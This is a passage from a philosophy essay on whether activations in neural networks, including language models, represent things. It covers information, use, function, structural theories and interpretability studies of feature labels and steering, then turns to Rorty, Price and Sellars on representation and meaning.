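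The same trick works for every state, because a full list of a state's triggers always reaches the maximum. If we accept less than the maximum, errors become possible, but the state then represents many things at once, since it also carries some information about leads, kennels and parks.

Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the person reaches left for things that are on the right. A natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are, even though the person's visual states carry exactly as much information about locations as before.

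### Use

Philosophers commonly add that the system must use the information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into experiments. She starts from three conditions popular among philosophers of cognitive science: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property of the input, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

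A probe that works on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties keep giving the same answers. The probes stand in for the way later layers might extract the information, so only certain probes are relevant. Harding suggests linear probes no larger than necessary. If the network then does worse in the expected way, it was using the information. For example, after reading "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers have removed the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would show only that they had damaged something else.

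To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the activations towards the right answer and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that an internal state misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving that state towards "noun" should make BERT more confident that the sentence is grammatical.

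Under this test, the fox is an error, because pushing the activations towards "not a dog" improves the classifier's answer. But this depends on the labels we supplied. If we had been testing for "dog or fox at dusk", the state would already have been right. Harding openly stipulates the task, assumes a true label for every input, and offers her conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a finished one. Her performance measure can be an ordinary loss function, which anyone can calculate from the outputs. The word "true" in "true label" is harder to remove, and the fox counts as a mistake because its true label is "not a dog".

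Yetman doesn't want representation to depend on a chosen task, because a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from anywhere in the city to anywhere else, not just how they made one trip. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature *z* of the world or the input if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about *z*.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to *z*.
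- The state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The second condition is a problem because it brings content into the definition of representation. A person who soaks up spilled milk with the map isn't using its information about streets, so Yetman requires the behaviour to depend on the state "in a content-relevant way". We could probably remove content again by requiring that if we give the state the value it has when *z* is different, the system behaves as it does when *z* is different. If we swap the map of Toronto for a map of Montreal, the driver takes different turns, but either map soaks up milk equally well. Researchers do roughly this when they copy activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another.

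Yetman does not require that a representation be able to misrepresent. One reason is that an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A map that is correct only about Toronto's highways is as good as a perfect one for a driver who never leaves them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier misrepresents the fox. The classifier's behaviour is as robustly related to dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk as it is to dogs. Since the four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation, the state seems to represent both, and so to be wrong about the fox under one description and right under the other.

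### Function

The most popular way to choose between the descriptions is to look at the past. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so it explains why there are still hearts. On the selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the effect of its predecessors that explains in this way why things of its kind still exist. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so we can describe it as malfunctioning without using any semantic words.

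Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea all built theories of content on functions of this kind. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, a representation is a state that carries information about something, has the function of carrying that information, and guides the system's behaviour because it carries it. Misrepresentation is then a malfunction. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

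Shea also counts learning from feedback as selection, and this includes the training of a neural network. If the classifier's training pictures included foxes with the label "fox", then firing on dogs reduced the loss and firing on foxes increased it. Training kept the "dog" state because it fired on dogs and despite its firing on foxes. Firing on a fox is therefore an error, even if nobody labels it as one. The definitions based only on present information and use can't give this result.

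The answer is less clear if the training set contained no foxes. A similar problem arises with frogs, which snap at small dark flying things. Most of these used to be flies, and flies are nutritious. Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the frog's state, which responds to small dark moving things, while Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state, which need food. For Shea, the frog has failed if it catches something that isn't a fly or isn't nutritious, so there are still two standards for failure. Harding notes that followers of Neander's early view usually deny that a state misrepresents when it worked normally in an unfavorable environment. They could hold that the classifier's state performed its function, because a doglike shape was present and the state responded to it.

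Mislabelled data causes a different problem. Suppose the training set did contain foxes at dusk, but the labellers mistook them for dogs. Firing on those foxes then reduced the loss, so it is part of what training selected for, and the classifier was right about the fox after all. We could exclude these labels because they were false, but "false" is a representational word.

Adding history also means that two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two networks give identical outputs for every input. On their view, the swamp network's states represent nothing because no process selected them for anything, though even a brief period of training would begin to change this. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a complete numerical description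 of a network doesn't settle what it represents. Knowing whether the network represents anything also doesn't help us predict its outputs, since the trained and swamp networks produce the same ones. What the trained network represents might still explain how it acquired its abilities, just as the function of a heart explains why animals have hearts.

A commenter on the dialogue about horses and cows would rather leave history out and call an activation mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. This suits language models because their predictions are probabilities, so a bad prediction is a low probability for the token that came next, but it also means that every mistake is about tokens.

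### Structure

Other theories start from resemblance. When a rat is in a familiar place, particular cells in its hippocampus fire. Cells that fire in neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections between them. We can pair cells with places so that the pattern of connections matches the pattern of distances. In several models of how rats plan routes, the animal uses this match to find a short path before it sets off.

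Newman showed, in his objection to Russell, that a match between relations among a system's internal states and relations in the world is easy to find and proves nothing by itself. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) draws on Shea to add two requirements. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how closely those relations match the ones outside. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this match would fail the second requirement because it has no effect on how well the frog catches flies.

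There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that certain models add to their activations when they go from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while a model was processing "China" pushed the output towards "Beijing", and adding it for "Somalia" pushed the output towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

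It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard three-dimensional arrangement of the colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. But the way people use colour words also mirrors how the colours are arranged. A model's success might depend only on the match between its activations and the statistics of words like "turquoise" and "navy", and the resemblance to real colours would be a side effect.

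Williams proposes an experiment to separate the possibilities. In ordinary text, "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the common pairings, and see which change helps the model more. In 2023, Chen and colleagues did roughly half of this with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They changed each model's activations for a city so that they matched its true latitude and longitude less well, and the models became significantly worse at naming the city's country. However, they did not run the same test for a match with word statistics. They also scored the answers against real geography, although both models had learned only to predict text.

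That objection matters because the theory now depends heavily on "success". Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody hears of it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, and succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams chooses between the tasks by looking at how the model was trained, so the structural theory's standard of success comes from the functional one. The standard must come from there in the fox example too. A network that places foxes nearer to cats than to dogs has a distorted map of the animals, but a network with a perfect map can still put this particular fox in the wrong place on it, and resemblance doesn't explain what makes the place wrong.

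### Whether text-trained models reach the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that has processed only text can still have states that carry information about more than text, because people produce text through their dealings with the world. A model's states carry information about uranium by way of people who wrote about it, and most of us are connected to uranium in much the same way. The connection is real, but informational connections are everywhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it harder to show that any state inside a model has the *function* of carrying information about the world.

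Their best argument concerns training after the initial stage of text prediction. Suppose people choose the more accurate of two answers, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Internal states that help the model give accurate answers persist because of a relation to the facts, so they acquire functions that involve the world. The model doesn't have to be reliable for this, because a state can have a function and often fail to perform it. Williams agrees that such training gives a model a different task from prediction, because the meaning of the answers has affected which dispositions last.

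This seems a plausible account of why ChatGPT's states might be about uranium, but it doesn't fully get rid of representational vocabulary. The selection works only because the people who judge the answers understand them and have beliefs about uranium, so the account again explains a network partly by what people represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't break their own rule, because it covers only the most basic representations and they don't count a model's states among these.

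In the initial stage of training, by contrast, the loss compares predicted tokens with actual ones. Applying this standard doesn't require anyone to understand the text, but it is unclear how it could give a state a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it sometimes can. Situations are far outnumbered by the ways to describe them, so a model can predict text more efficiently if it keeps track of the situation. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Yetman reports that it made legal moves 99.98% of the time even when its training data had left out a quarter of the game tree. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its activations that correspond to whether a square is "mine", "yours" or empty. When they altered the activations to flip a square, the predicted moves changed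 to suit the altered board.

This is strong evidence that the network tracks and uses something with the structure of the board, but it doesn't show that what it tracks is a board. In an accurate record of a game, the moves completely determine the position. A state that tracks the disc on a given square therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list of moves, and training could never have favoured tracking one over the other.

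Robots may be a better case for a reductionist. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. But they point to newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training joins perception to action. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help bring about a result in the world. If the result is that a cup ends up on a shelf, we can state the standard of success as an object description, without mentioning anyone's understanding of a sentence.

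### When causes and effects suggest different labels

All of these accounts assume that a state's causes and effects point to the same content, as they did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this holds for about 12,000 neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

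They compared labels based on three kinds of evidence. The usual method uses the passages on which a feature is most active. A second multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that convert a model's final activations into token scores, to find the tokens whose scores the direction raises most. A third amplifies the feature and records which tokens' scores change most. Another language model then turned each set of evidence into a short description.

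Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features picked at random. A language model then chose which of the three batches of text fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

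Labels based on inputs generally did better in the input test, and those based on outputs in the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined the evidence usually did best in both. One feature was most active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promoted the idea of war. Neither observation gives the right label alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

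Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13, they found no clear relation. They considered only labels that had passed both tests, so we can't infer from these numbers how common mismatches are among features in general.

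Some features never fire on any passage in a large collection. Such a feature carries no information in that collection because its value never varies, but it still has effects when researchers switch it on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the effects of 1,850 of these "dead" features to guess what might activate them. They succeeded with 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers, which compute some of the updates to it. A feature's effects can therefore help identify what activates it, though most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, unlike normal text.

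Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that input and output roles tend to belong to different features. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how far amplifying the feature raises the highest-ranked token on the list after the neutral words "In my experience,". Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Few features scored highly on both.

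A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

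The difference matters for controlling a model. On a steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and obtained average scores of 0.55 and 0.47 in two layers of Gemma-2 9B. Earlier researchers had reported 0.19 and 0.14 for the same kind of method, and Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold. But their own run without the filter had already reached 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter's contribution is much smaller. Later work also suggests that the difference matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) started from features that were more active on task prompts than on neutral ones. Between 2.7% and 46% of the features in a layer failed to respond sufficiently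 at the strongest setting tested. The worst layer was a deep one, which is in some tension with the finding that late features are the best for steering.

These cases don't refute a role theorist. A role includes both causes and effects, so a label based on only one of them describes it incompletely. The war feature needs a longer label. The "primary" and "hair" features need the distinction between belief-like and goal-like states from the thermostat example. Yetman's conditions apply only to belief-like states. The "primary" feature looks like one of those, while the "hair" feature is closer to an instruction to produce a word. It is mistaken only if "hair" is the wrong word to write next, whether or not there is hair in the passage.

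Where the two labels have no clear relation, it is sensible to describe the feature's role without claiming that it represents either thing. The feature may have no content, or it may have content that English has no word for, which Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest is possible for systems with such unfamiliar histories.

Mismatches between a feature's causes and effects can even help us decide whether firing on a fox is a mistake. Suppose that a feature in a captioning model fires on both dogs and foxes, but raises the probability only of words like "leash" and "kennel". Its causes suggest the label "dog or fox", but its effects improve captions of dogs and spoil captions of foxes. That gives us a reason to label it "dog" and count firing on foxes as a mistake. Millikan's approach is similar, since she asks what the mechanisms that use a state need. If the feature had promoted "fur" and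 "tail" instead, firing on foxes would not be a mistake. We could not distinguish these two features by the information they carry, because they fire on exactly the same pictures.

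## Rorty and Price: why some pragmatists drop representation

Theories based on information, use, history and structure differ on which relation to dogs makes an activation represent dogs, but they all assume there is one. Richard Rorty and Huw Price think it is a mistake to look for such a relation, at least in human language. Both are pragmatists, which here means that they explain words and thoughts by what people do with them. They argue against representationalism, which Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, describes as the idea that truth and reference are substantial relations between language or thought and the world, and that these relations explain something.

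### Rorty's argument

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty attacks a picture of the mind that goes back to Descartes. On this picture, a person who sees a bridge knows about it only through an idea of it. If knowing about that idea takes a second idea, knowing about the second takes a third, and so on without end. So the picture needs some states that a person knows just by having them. If there are none, nothing inside the person supports any belief about the world, and scepticism follows.

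Philosophers proposed two kinds of state to end the series. One was sensation, because a person in pain seems to know it without further evidence. The other was the grasp of a meaning, because anyone who understands "bachelors are unmarried" seems to know that it is true. Rorty thought that Sellars had refuted the first proposal and Quine the second. Sellars argued that a sensation can cause a belief, but that knowledge also requires mastering concepts and being able to give reasons. Quine argued that we can't draw a line between what people know just by understanding words and what they merely believe very firmly. If both were right, no state is meaningful or known just by occurring, and we have to either accept scepticism or give up Descartes' picture, as Rorty did.

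This left Rorty with causes and reasons, but no relation between thought and the world that is both causal and rational. A bridge can cause somebody to say "there's a bridge", but Rorty agreed with Donald Davidson that only another belief can be a reason for believing it. According to Knowles, Rorty concluded that language and the world are related only causally, not semantically, and that we should aim to cope with reality rather than copy it. On this view, we call a statement true mostly to compliment it, or to warn that a future audience may change our minds.

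The argument is much stronger against Descartes than against the claim that an activation represents a dog. Nobody thinks that an image classifier has to know about its own activations before it can respond to dogs. Researchers attribute content to the activations from outside, much as a mechanic does with a fuel gauge, so the series of ideas never starts. On the reductive theories, a state also doesn't get its meaning just by occurring, as the case of the swamp network showed. The gap between causes and reasons does carry over, though, because we can't learn from a list of the "dog" state's triggers when it would be right for the state to fire.

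Brandom, Rorty's student, accepts much of this argument but thinks representation should be explained better rather than dismissed. Rorty partly revised his position in 2000, after Bjørn Ramberg criticised him using Davidson's work on how speakers interpret each other. According to Rydenfelt (2026), Rorty decided he had been wrong to think that rejecting representationalism meant denying that true statements get things right. Some readers took this to mean that he was ready to give up his whole position. Knowles doubts that Rorty should have conceded so much, because the new relation of "getting it right" is semantic and not purely causal. But a person can consistently say that a statement gets things right without believing that this relation explains how the statement came to mean what it does.

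### Captain Cook's chart

Simon Blackburn, who shares much of Rorty's outlook, objected to the contrast between coping and copying. Sailors who used Captain Cook's charts coped well on unfamiliar coasts because the charts were accurate. Similarly, a driver who trusts a fuel gauge gets home because the needle falls as the tank empties. Saying only that the chart and the gauge help people cope leaves out why they help.

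Failures need the same kind of explanation. Cook's chart of New Zealand showed Banks Peninsula as an island, so a captain who planned to sail behind it would have found land in the way. Knowing that the chart usually works would not help the captain predict where it will fail, but comparing it with the coastline would.

Rorty could answer that "accurate" is only our compliment to charts that work. But then the word couldn't explain why they work. A more promising reply is to explain each success separately, without the word. For example, the ship survived because the captain saw a mark on the paper and turned north, and there was a reef straight ahead. "The chart is accurate" would then be shorthand for many such explanations. This is reasonable for a single sentence such as "there is a reef ahead". It is less convincing for a chart, because the chart has a relation to the coast, whatever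 we call it, that anyone can measure. They can compare the proportions between distances on the paper with those along the coast, and use the result to predict how well strangers will navigate.

So Blackburn seems to be right about charts and gauges. It is much less obvious that a relation like this explains what people mean by "good", "probably" or "seven", and Price begins his case against representation with such words.

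### Asking what a word is for

Many philosophers ask where value, probability or meaning fits into the world that science describes. Price calls this approach object naturalism. An object naturalist asks what the word "good" refers to among natural things, and so assumes that words work by referring. Price recommends asking instead why creatures like us have the word "good", and what we would be unable to do without it. He calls this subject naturalism, because it starts from the idea that speakers are natural creatures.

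The best-known answer for moral words is expressivism. On this view, people who say that stealing is wrong are expressing disapproval of stealing, not describing a property it has. Having a public way to express such attitudes helps them argue, change each other's minds and act together. Expressivists can say all this without mentioning a fact of wrongness that the word "wrong" corresponds to.

Price applies the method to the word "true". He imagines a tribe, the Mo'ans, who voice their opinions but follow only two rules. They criticise speakers who are insincere and speakers whose opinions are unjustified by their own lights. If two sincere and careful Mo'ans disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous, neither finds fault with the other, just as we don't when we disagree about ice cream. They lack a third rule, under which disagreement is itself a sign that somebody is mistaken. Price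 thinks "true" and "false" add this rule to our practice, and he calls truth "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another".

Rorty first replied by suggesting that we argue when we need to cooperate and let things drop when we don't, so we would argue even about ice cream if the manufacturers decided to make only one flavour. Price pointed out that people argue about plenty of things on which no cooperation depends, including philosophy. Rorty then doubted that a tribe like the Mo'ans could exist, because a group whose members never try to correct one another would not have a language. In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (Price, 2026), Price takes this as support for his own view, because the third rule makes an enormous difference if removing it also removes assertion.

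In the same essay, Price makes clear that this is far from a definition. Davidson held that truth is too basic to define in simpler terms, and that we can't say in non-mental vocabulary what it is to grasp the idea of error. Price is willing to grant this, but he thinks we can still ask what our ancestors had to start doing to have such an idea. His answer is that they began to praise speakers they agreed with and blame those they didn't, which only required a new use for existing habits of praise and blame. Price admits that he also needs an account of disagreement that doesn't describe it as recognising that somebody has said something false. He thinks Davidson supplies part of one. Two animals that have always reacted alike to some danger may one day react differently, and when the danger fails to appear, there is room for the idea that one of them made a mistake.

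Price therefore uses functional role for a different purpose than Lewis did. He uses it to explain why people have the words "true" and "refers", not to define what it is for an inner state to represent something, so his explanation can succeed even if every such definition fails.

### From minimalism to global expressivism

Semantic minimalism is the view that "true" and "refers" are useful logical devices and name no substantial relation between words and world. On this view, patterns like these tell us nearly everything about them:

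- "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
- "London" refers to London.

The words are useful because they let us generalise. For example, someone who has forgotten the details of a witness's testimony can still say that everything the witness said was true.

Expressivists about morality have a good reason to like minimalism. They want to be able to agree that "stealing is wrong" is true, and on this view, to do so is just to say that stealing is wrong. Most of them are local expressivists, as Blackburn is. They explain moral talk without using the idea of representation, but think that talk about trees or electrons needs it. Price argues that they can't stop there. Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, sets out his reasoning in numbered steps, which come to this:

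1. Minimalism is true of every representational concept, so none of these concepts plays a significant role in a mature theory of language and thought.
2. If none of them plays a significant role in such a theory, we can explain every kind of language and thought without them.
3. Therefore we can explain every kind of language and thought without representational concepts.

The conclusion is global expressivism, the view that representing the world never explains a sentence's meaning or use. People can still say that a sentence represents the world.

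The second premise is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the first, which goes well beyond the patterns about snow and London. Those patterns concern how people use certain words. We can't learn from them whether some relation between words and the world, perhaps one with no everyday name, helps explain anything. Similarly, the Earth's rotation explains why we see the sun rise, even though "sunrise" is only a convenient way of speaking.

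Simpson gives a counterexample to the first premise. A thermometer tracks the temperature because the temperature causes its reading, and something similar, though more complicated, holds between trees and many uses of the word "tree". Saying that a word tracks something already suggests a causal explanation of its use, so tracking must have an explanatory role. Local expressivists count tracking as a representational concept, and they can be minimalists about "true" without being minimalists about tracking.

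Price could reply that he means only concepts general enough to cover all sentences or all names, as truth and reference do. Simpson thinks this saves the premise but weakens the conclusion, which becomes that no *general* relation of representation explains language. Blackburn can accept that and still explain the word "tree" in terms of tracking. On this reading, the argument doesn't rule out that representation explains particular cases.

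Price's second argument relies on the success of expressivism about morals. Expressivists say that people put their moral attitudes into sentences that look like descriptions because this helps them compare and adjust those attitudes. If that explanation succeeds, it should work even better for ordinary beliefs, because creatures that live together have at least as much need to bring their beliefs into line. Simpson replies that this explains the sentences but not the states of mind behind them. We may be able to explain why people express the belief that grass is green without mentioning representation, but it doesn't follow that we can say what the belief is without mentioning it.

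This second objection matters especially for neural networks, because interpretability researchers study the internal states that produce the sentences. Explaining why it is useful for a language model to produce declarative sentences would barely address their question about those states.

### E-representation and i-representation

Price doesn't deny that tracking exists. He thinks the word "representation" covers two notions that philosophers keep confusing.

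The first is e-representation, as in fuel gauges, barometers and the senses of animals. Some feature of a system varies with some feature of its surroundings through a causal mechanism, or at least has the function of doing so. The second is i-representation. Something is an i-representation because of its place in a network of other items of the same general kind, as a word has a place in a practice of asserting things and drawing conclusions from them. Price says the network may be inferential, causal or even computational, and the 2026 essay adds that it may be social and extend beyond any single speaker. To tell whether something is an i-representation, we look at the other items in the network, not at the world outside it.

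On this view, all statements are i-representations, and only some are also e-representations. "The tank is half empty" may be both, whereas "stealing is wrong" is only an i-representation. Some critics think only i-representations deserve to be called representations, and others, as Price notes, think only e-representations do. A third group thinks a real representation would have to be both, and concludes that there are none.

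Price can use this distinction to answer the examples of the chart and the gauge. He can agree that they help people because they match the coast and the fuel level. E-representation is a natural relation that scientists can study like any other, and it is one of the jobs some language does. But it is not what "true" and "refers" mean, and we have no reason to expect every statement we call true to e-represent something.

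Blackburn might feel vindicated, since he wanted a line between talk that tracks the world and talk that doesn't, and Price has drawn one. Simpson says that Price's two notions mark the same line the local expressivists had already drawn, in different terminology. Knowles sees a deeper difficulty. If people learned that they blame each other for disagreeing only because the habit encourages them to converge, they might well stop caring who was right. To show why the habit is still worth keeping, Price may have to say that it helps us track the truth about our surroundings, which would again separate talk that tracks the world from other talk. Price had already gone some way in this direction in a reply to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, where he suggested that assertion may have begun as a tool for coordinating e-representations. He still resists the idea that reference simply is tracking,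 even for words such as "tree" or "London".

Gibbard holds that idea about scientific and everyday descriptive words. He points out that the pattern for "London" covers only words in the speaker's own language. To extend it to the French "Londres", we also need to know that the two words refer to the same thing, which Gibbard explains by saying that both track the same city. For "good" and the French "bon", he says instead that the two words play corresponding parts in expressing approval. Price sees no need for two explanations. He thinks that in both cases the words refer to the same thing because the same rule governs their use.

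A rule for using a word can mention tracking, a causal relation between the word and the world. Price borrows an example from Michael Williams, who holds that a person has mastered "red", as a word for reporting what is in view, only if the person reliably says "that's red" when red things are present and not otherwise. If we replaced this condition with "the person uses 'red' to refer to red things", we would lose the information about when the person says "that's red", which made the rule worth stating.

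Covariation can't be enough for reference either. People normally say "that's good" when they approve of something, so the sentence covaries with their approval. If that made it a statement about their approval, two people who disagreed about whether a politician was good would not be contradicting each other. The same principle would make "snow is white" a report that the speaker believes snow is white, and make that report a report of a further belief, without end. This is a good argument against identifying reference with covariation in general. It doesn't refute theories that add use or selection to covariation, because those additions are meant to determine which of a state's many correlations count as reference.

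### Which kind of representation an activation has

Price's examples are gauges, frogs and speakers, and neither essay considers neural networks, so to apply the distinction to activations is to extend it.

Some activations look like clear cases of e-representation. A network might steer a robot by camera, with one activation that rises and falls with the distance to a wall because training favoured activations that did so. That activation resembles a gauge in every respect that matters to Price. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is less like a gauge. Its surroundings are the text in front of the model, and it most plainly varies with whether that text mentions the bridge. If the bridge closed tomorrow, nothing in the network would change until somebody wrote about the closure and the text reached the model.

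Whether activations are i-representations depends on how strictly we read the definition. A place in a computational network counts, and every activation has one, including those researchers would never think of labelling. Activations are i-representations in this sense, but that doesn't distinguish the bridge feature from noise. If we require a place in a practice of assertion and inference, the model's outputs are better candidates. A user can dispute the sentence "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", ask for reasons, or conclude from it that something has gone wrong with the model, but nobody treats a direction in the residual stream this way.

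Minimalism isn't an easy third option. The pattern for "London" doesn't apply to a list of numbers, because the list isn't a word in anybody's language. To extend the pattern to the list as Price extends it to "Londres", we would have to find an English expression with the same rule of use. The feature has typical causes and effects, as the name of the bridge does, but it doesn't follow a rule in any obvious sense.

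E-representation is the most useful of these notions for a reductionist, and it may seem to be all a reductionist wanted. It is a relation in the world, it explains behaviour, and Price himself leaves its study to science. Someone interested only in activations also doesn't need to account for moral language. Even if no single relation explains all talk, a relation may still explain what a robot's distance activation represents.

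But Price's distinction doesn't settle what counts as an error in a gauge-like state. He says that an e-representation varies with its surroundings or is "in some sense" intended to, and we need a theory of function to specify that sense. He rightly lists the puzzle about the frog and its flies as a problem about e-representation, but the distinction doesn't solve it.

A more ambitious reductionist might claim that the word "reference" has always stood for some pattern of covariation. The 2026 essay objects that this project is circular, as part of a wider argument that we can only theorise from inside the language we have. Countless patterns connect a word with the world, and something has to determine which of them is reference. The obvious candidate is our use of the word "reference", perhaps summed up in a Ramsey sentence. But this assumes that our use of the word already picks out one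 pattern, and the project was supposed to establish whether words pick things out in this way. The objection has less force against researchers who define a relation, show that it predicts what a network will do, and don't mind whether it deserves the name "reference".

For a language model, the greater difficulty is still the word "mentions", which we need to say what the bridge feature tracks. Price's approach suggests separating two links. The link between the activation and the text is e-representation, and the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet give good evidence of it. The link between the text and the bridge consists in how English speakers use the bridge's name, including what they say when standing in front of it. If this is right, nobody has to find a single natural relation between the activation and the bridge, but researchers need an account of what people do with words to say what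 the feature tracks.

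## Sellars and Brandom: how other pragmatists explain representation through use

Rorty took part of his case against representation from Sellars, who also had a positive theory of meaning based on what people do with words. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars argued that when we say what a word means, we classify it by its use rather than relate it to anything in the world.

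### "Rot" means red

The sentence "'Rot' (in German) means red" has the same grammar as "Norway borders Sweden", so it seems to report a relation between a word and a colour. Sellars tested this impression on a word that nobody would take for a name: "'Und' (in German) means and." There is no obvious object for "and" to pick out, and the word isn't joining anything here, though it normally would. Putting it in quotation marks doesn't help, because from "'und' means 'and'" we learn only that the two words have the same meaning, which a person could know without knowing what either means. The original sentence gives the meaning of "und" to anyone who can already use "and".

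Sellars's explanation is that we hold up one of our own words as a sample of a job. Someone might explain baseball to a cricket fan like this, by saying that the pitcher is the bowler. Sellars invented dot quotes to write the idea down. Anything is a ·red· if it functions in its own language as "red" functions in ours, whatever it looks or sounds like. The sentence about German then becomes:

> "Rot"s, in German, are ·red·s.

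This has the form of "whales are mammals". "Means" is now a special form of "are", which is why Sellars says that meaning is not a relation. He treats "stands for" in the same way. On his analysis, "'Dreieckig' stands for triangularity" puts "dreieckig" in the class of ·triangular·s, though it seems to connect a German word with an abstract object. He compares such sentences with "The pub is the poor man's club", which is a remark about pubs in general that looks like an identity statement.

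A word's function consists of the rule-governed moves that speakers make with it. Sellars describes three kinds, which for "red" might look like this:

- **Entry:** somebody looks at a ripe tomato and says, or is ready to say, "this is red".
- **Inference:** somebody who says "this is red" goes on to "this is coloured", and avoids "this is red and green all over".
- **Exit:** somebody says "I will now pick up the red one" and picks it up.

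Sellars thought that the combinations of sentences speakers avoid matter more than the ones they produce. If Tom is willing to say "it is raining and it is not raining", even when the weather matters to him, then he is only making noises when he utters "it is not raining", rather than saying that it is not raining.

None of these descriptions uses "means" or "refers". Sellars claims that one could describe all the rule-governed regularities of a language this way, without any statement about meaning. He also thinks that in practice we can't manage without such statements, because competent speakers have a feel for functions that they could hardly spell out as rules. So he would say that representational vocabulary can be replaced in principle but not in practice. He doesn't show that it can be replaced even in principle, since he doesn't give the full description for any word. Such a description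 is much easier to imagine for "and", where a few rules of inference nearly suffice, than for the name of a bridge.

Sellars thought that although "means" doesn't report a relation between language and the world, another relation does connect them. *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy* (Koons and Sachs, 2022) explains this relation, which he called picturing. It is non-semantic and resembles the relation between a map and a region. People can give reasons for and against the sentence "The red tomato is on the brown table." But an utterance of it is also a noise with causes and effects, and people's habits can make such noises correspond to the layout of a kitchen.

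Sellars imagined a robot that moves about and records on a tape what it detects. If the tape shows thunder after lightning several times, and never lightning without thunder, the robot prints a general sentence saying that thunder follows lightning. Whenever it prints "I shall now do A", it does A. The patterns on the tape picture the robot's surroundings only because of how the robot's other parts add to them, scan them and respond to them. This picturing resembles what Price calls e-representation. But Price treats tracking and inference as two separate notions of representation, while Sellars requires both for a thought about the observable world. According to Koons and Sachs, he held that inferential connections give a thought its content, and that covariation with the environment makes the content empirical.

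### The bridge label as a classification

Sellars wrote about words, not activations, but his analysis extends naturally to the labels researchers give features. On this extended view, a researcher who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" is saying that the feature plays roughly the same role in the model that the phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge" plays for us.

Sellars's analysis helps explain the word "mentions". The six Wikipedia sentences that excited the feature have no string in common, but each contains a ·Golden Gate Bridge·, an expression that functions in its language as "Golden Gate Bridge" does in English. That function includes what people say when they stand in front of the bridge, what they conclude from those statements, and where they then drive. A full description would be very long, but it would involve only people, noises, marks and a bridge, apart from the rules, which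 are a separate problem.

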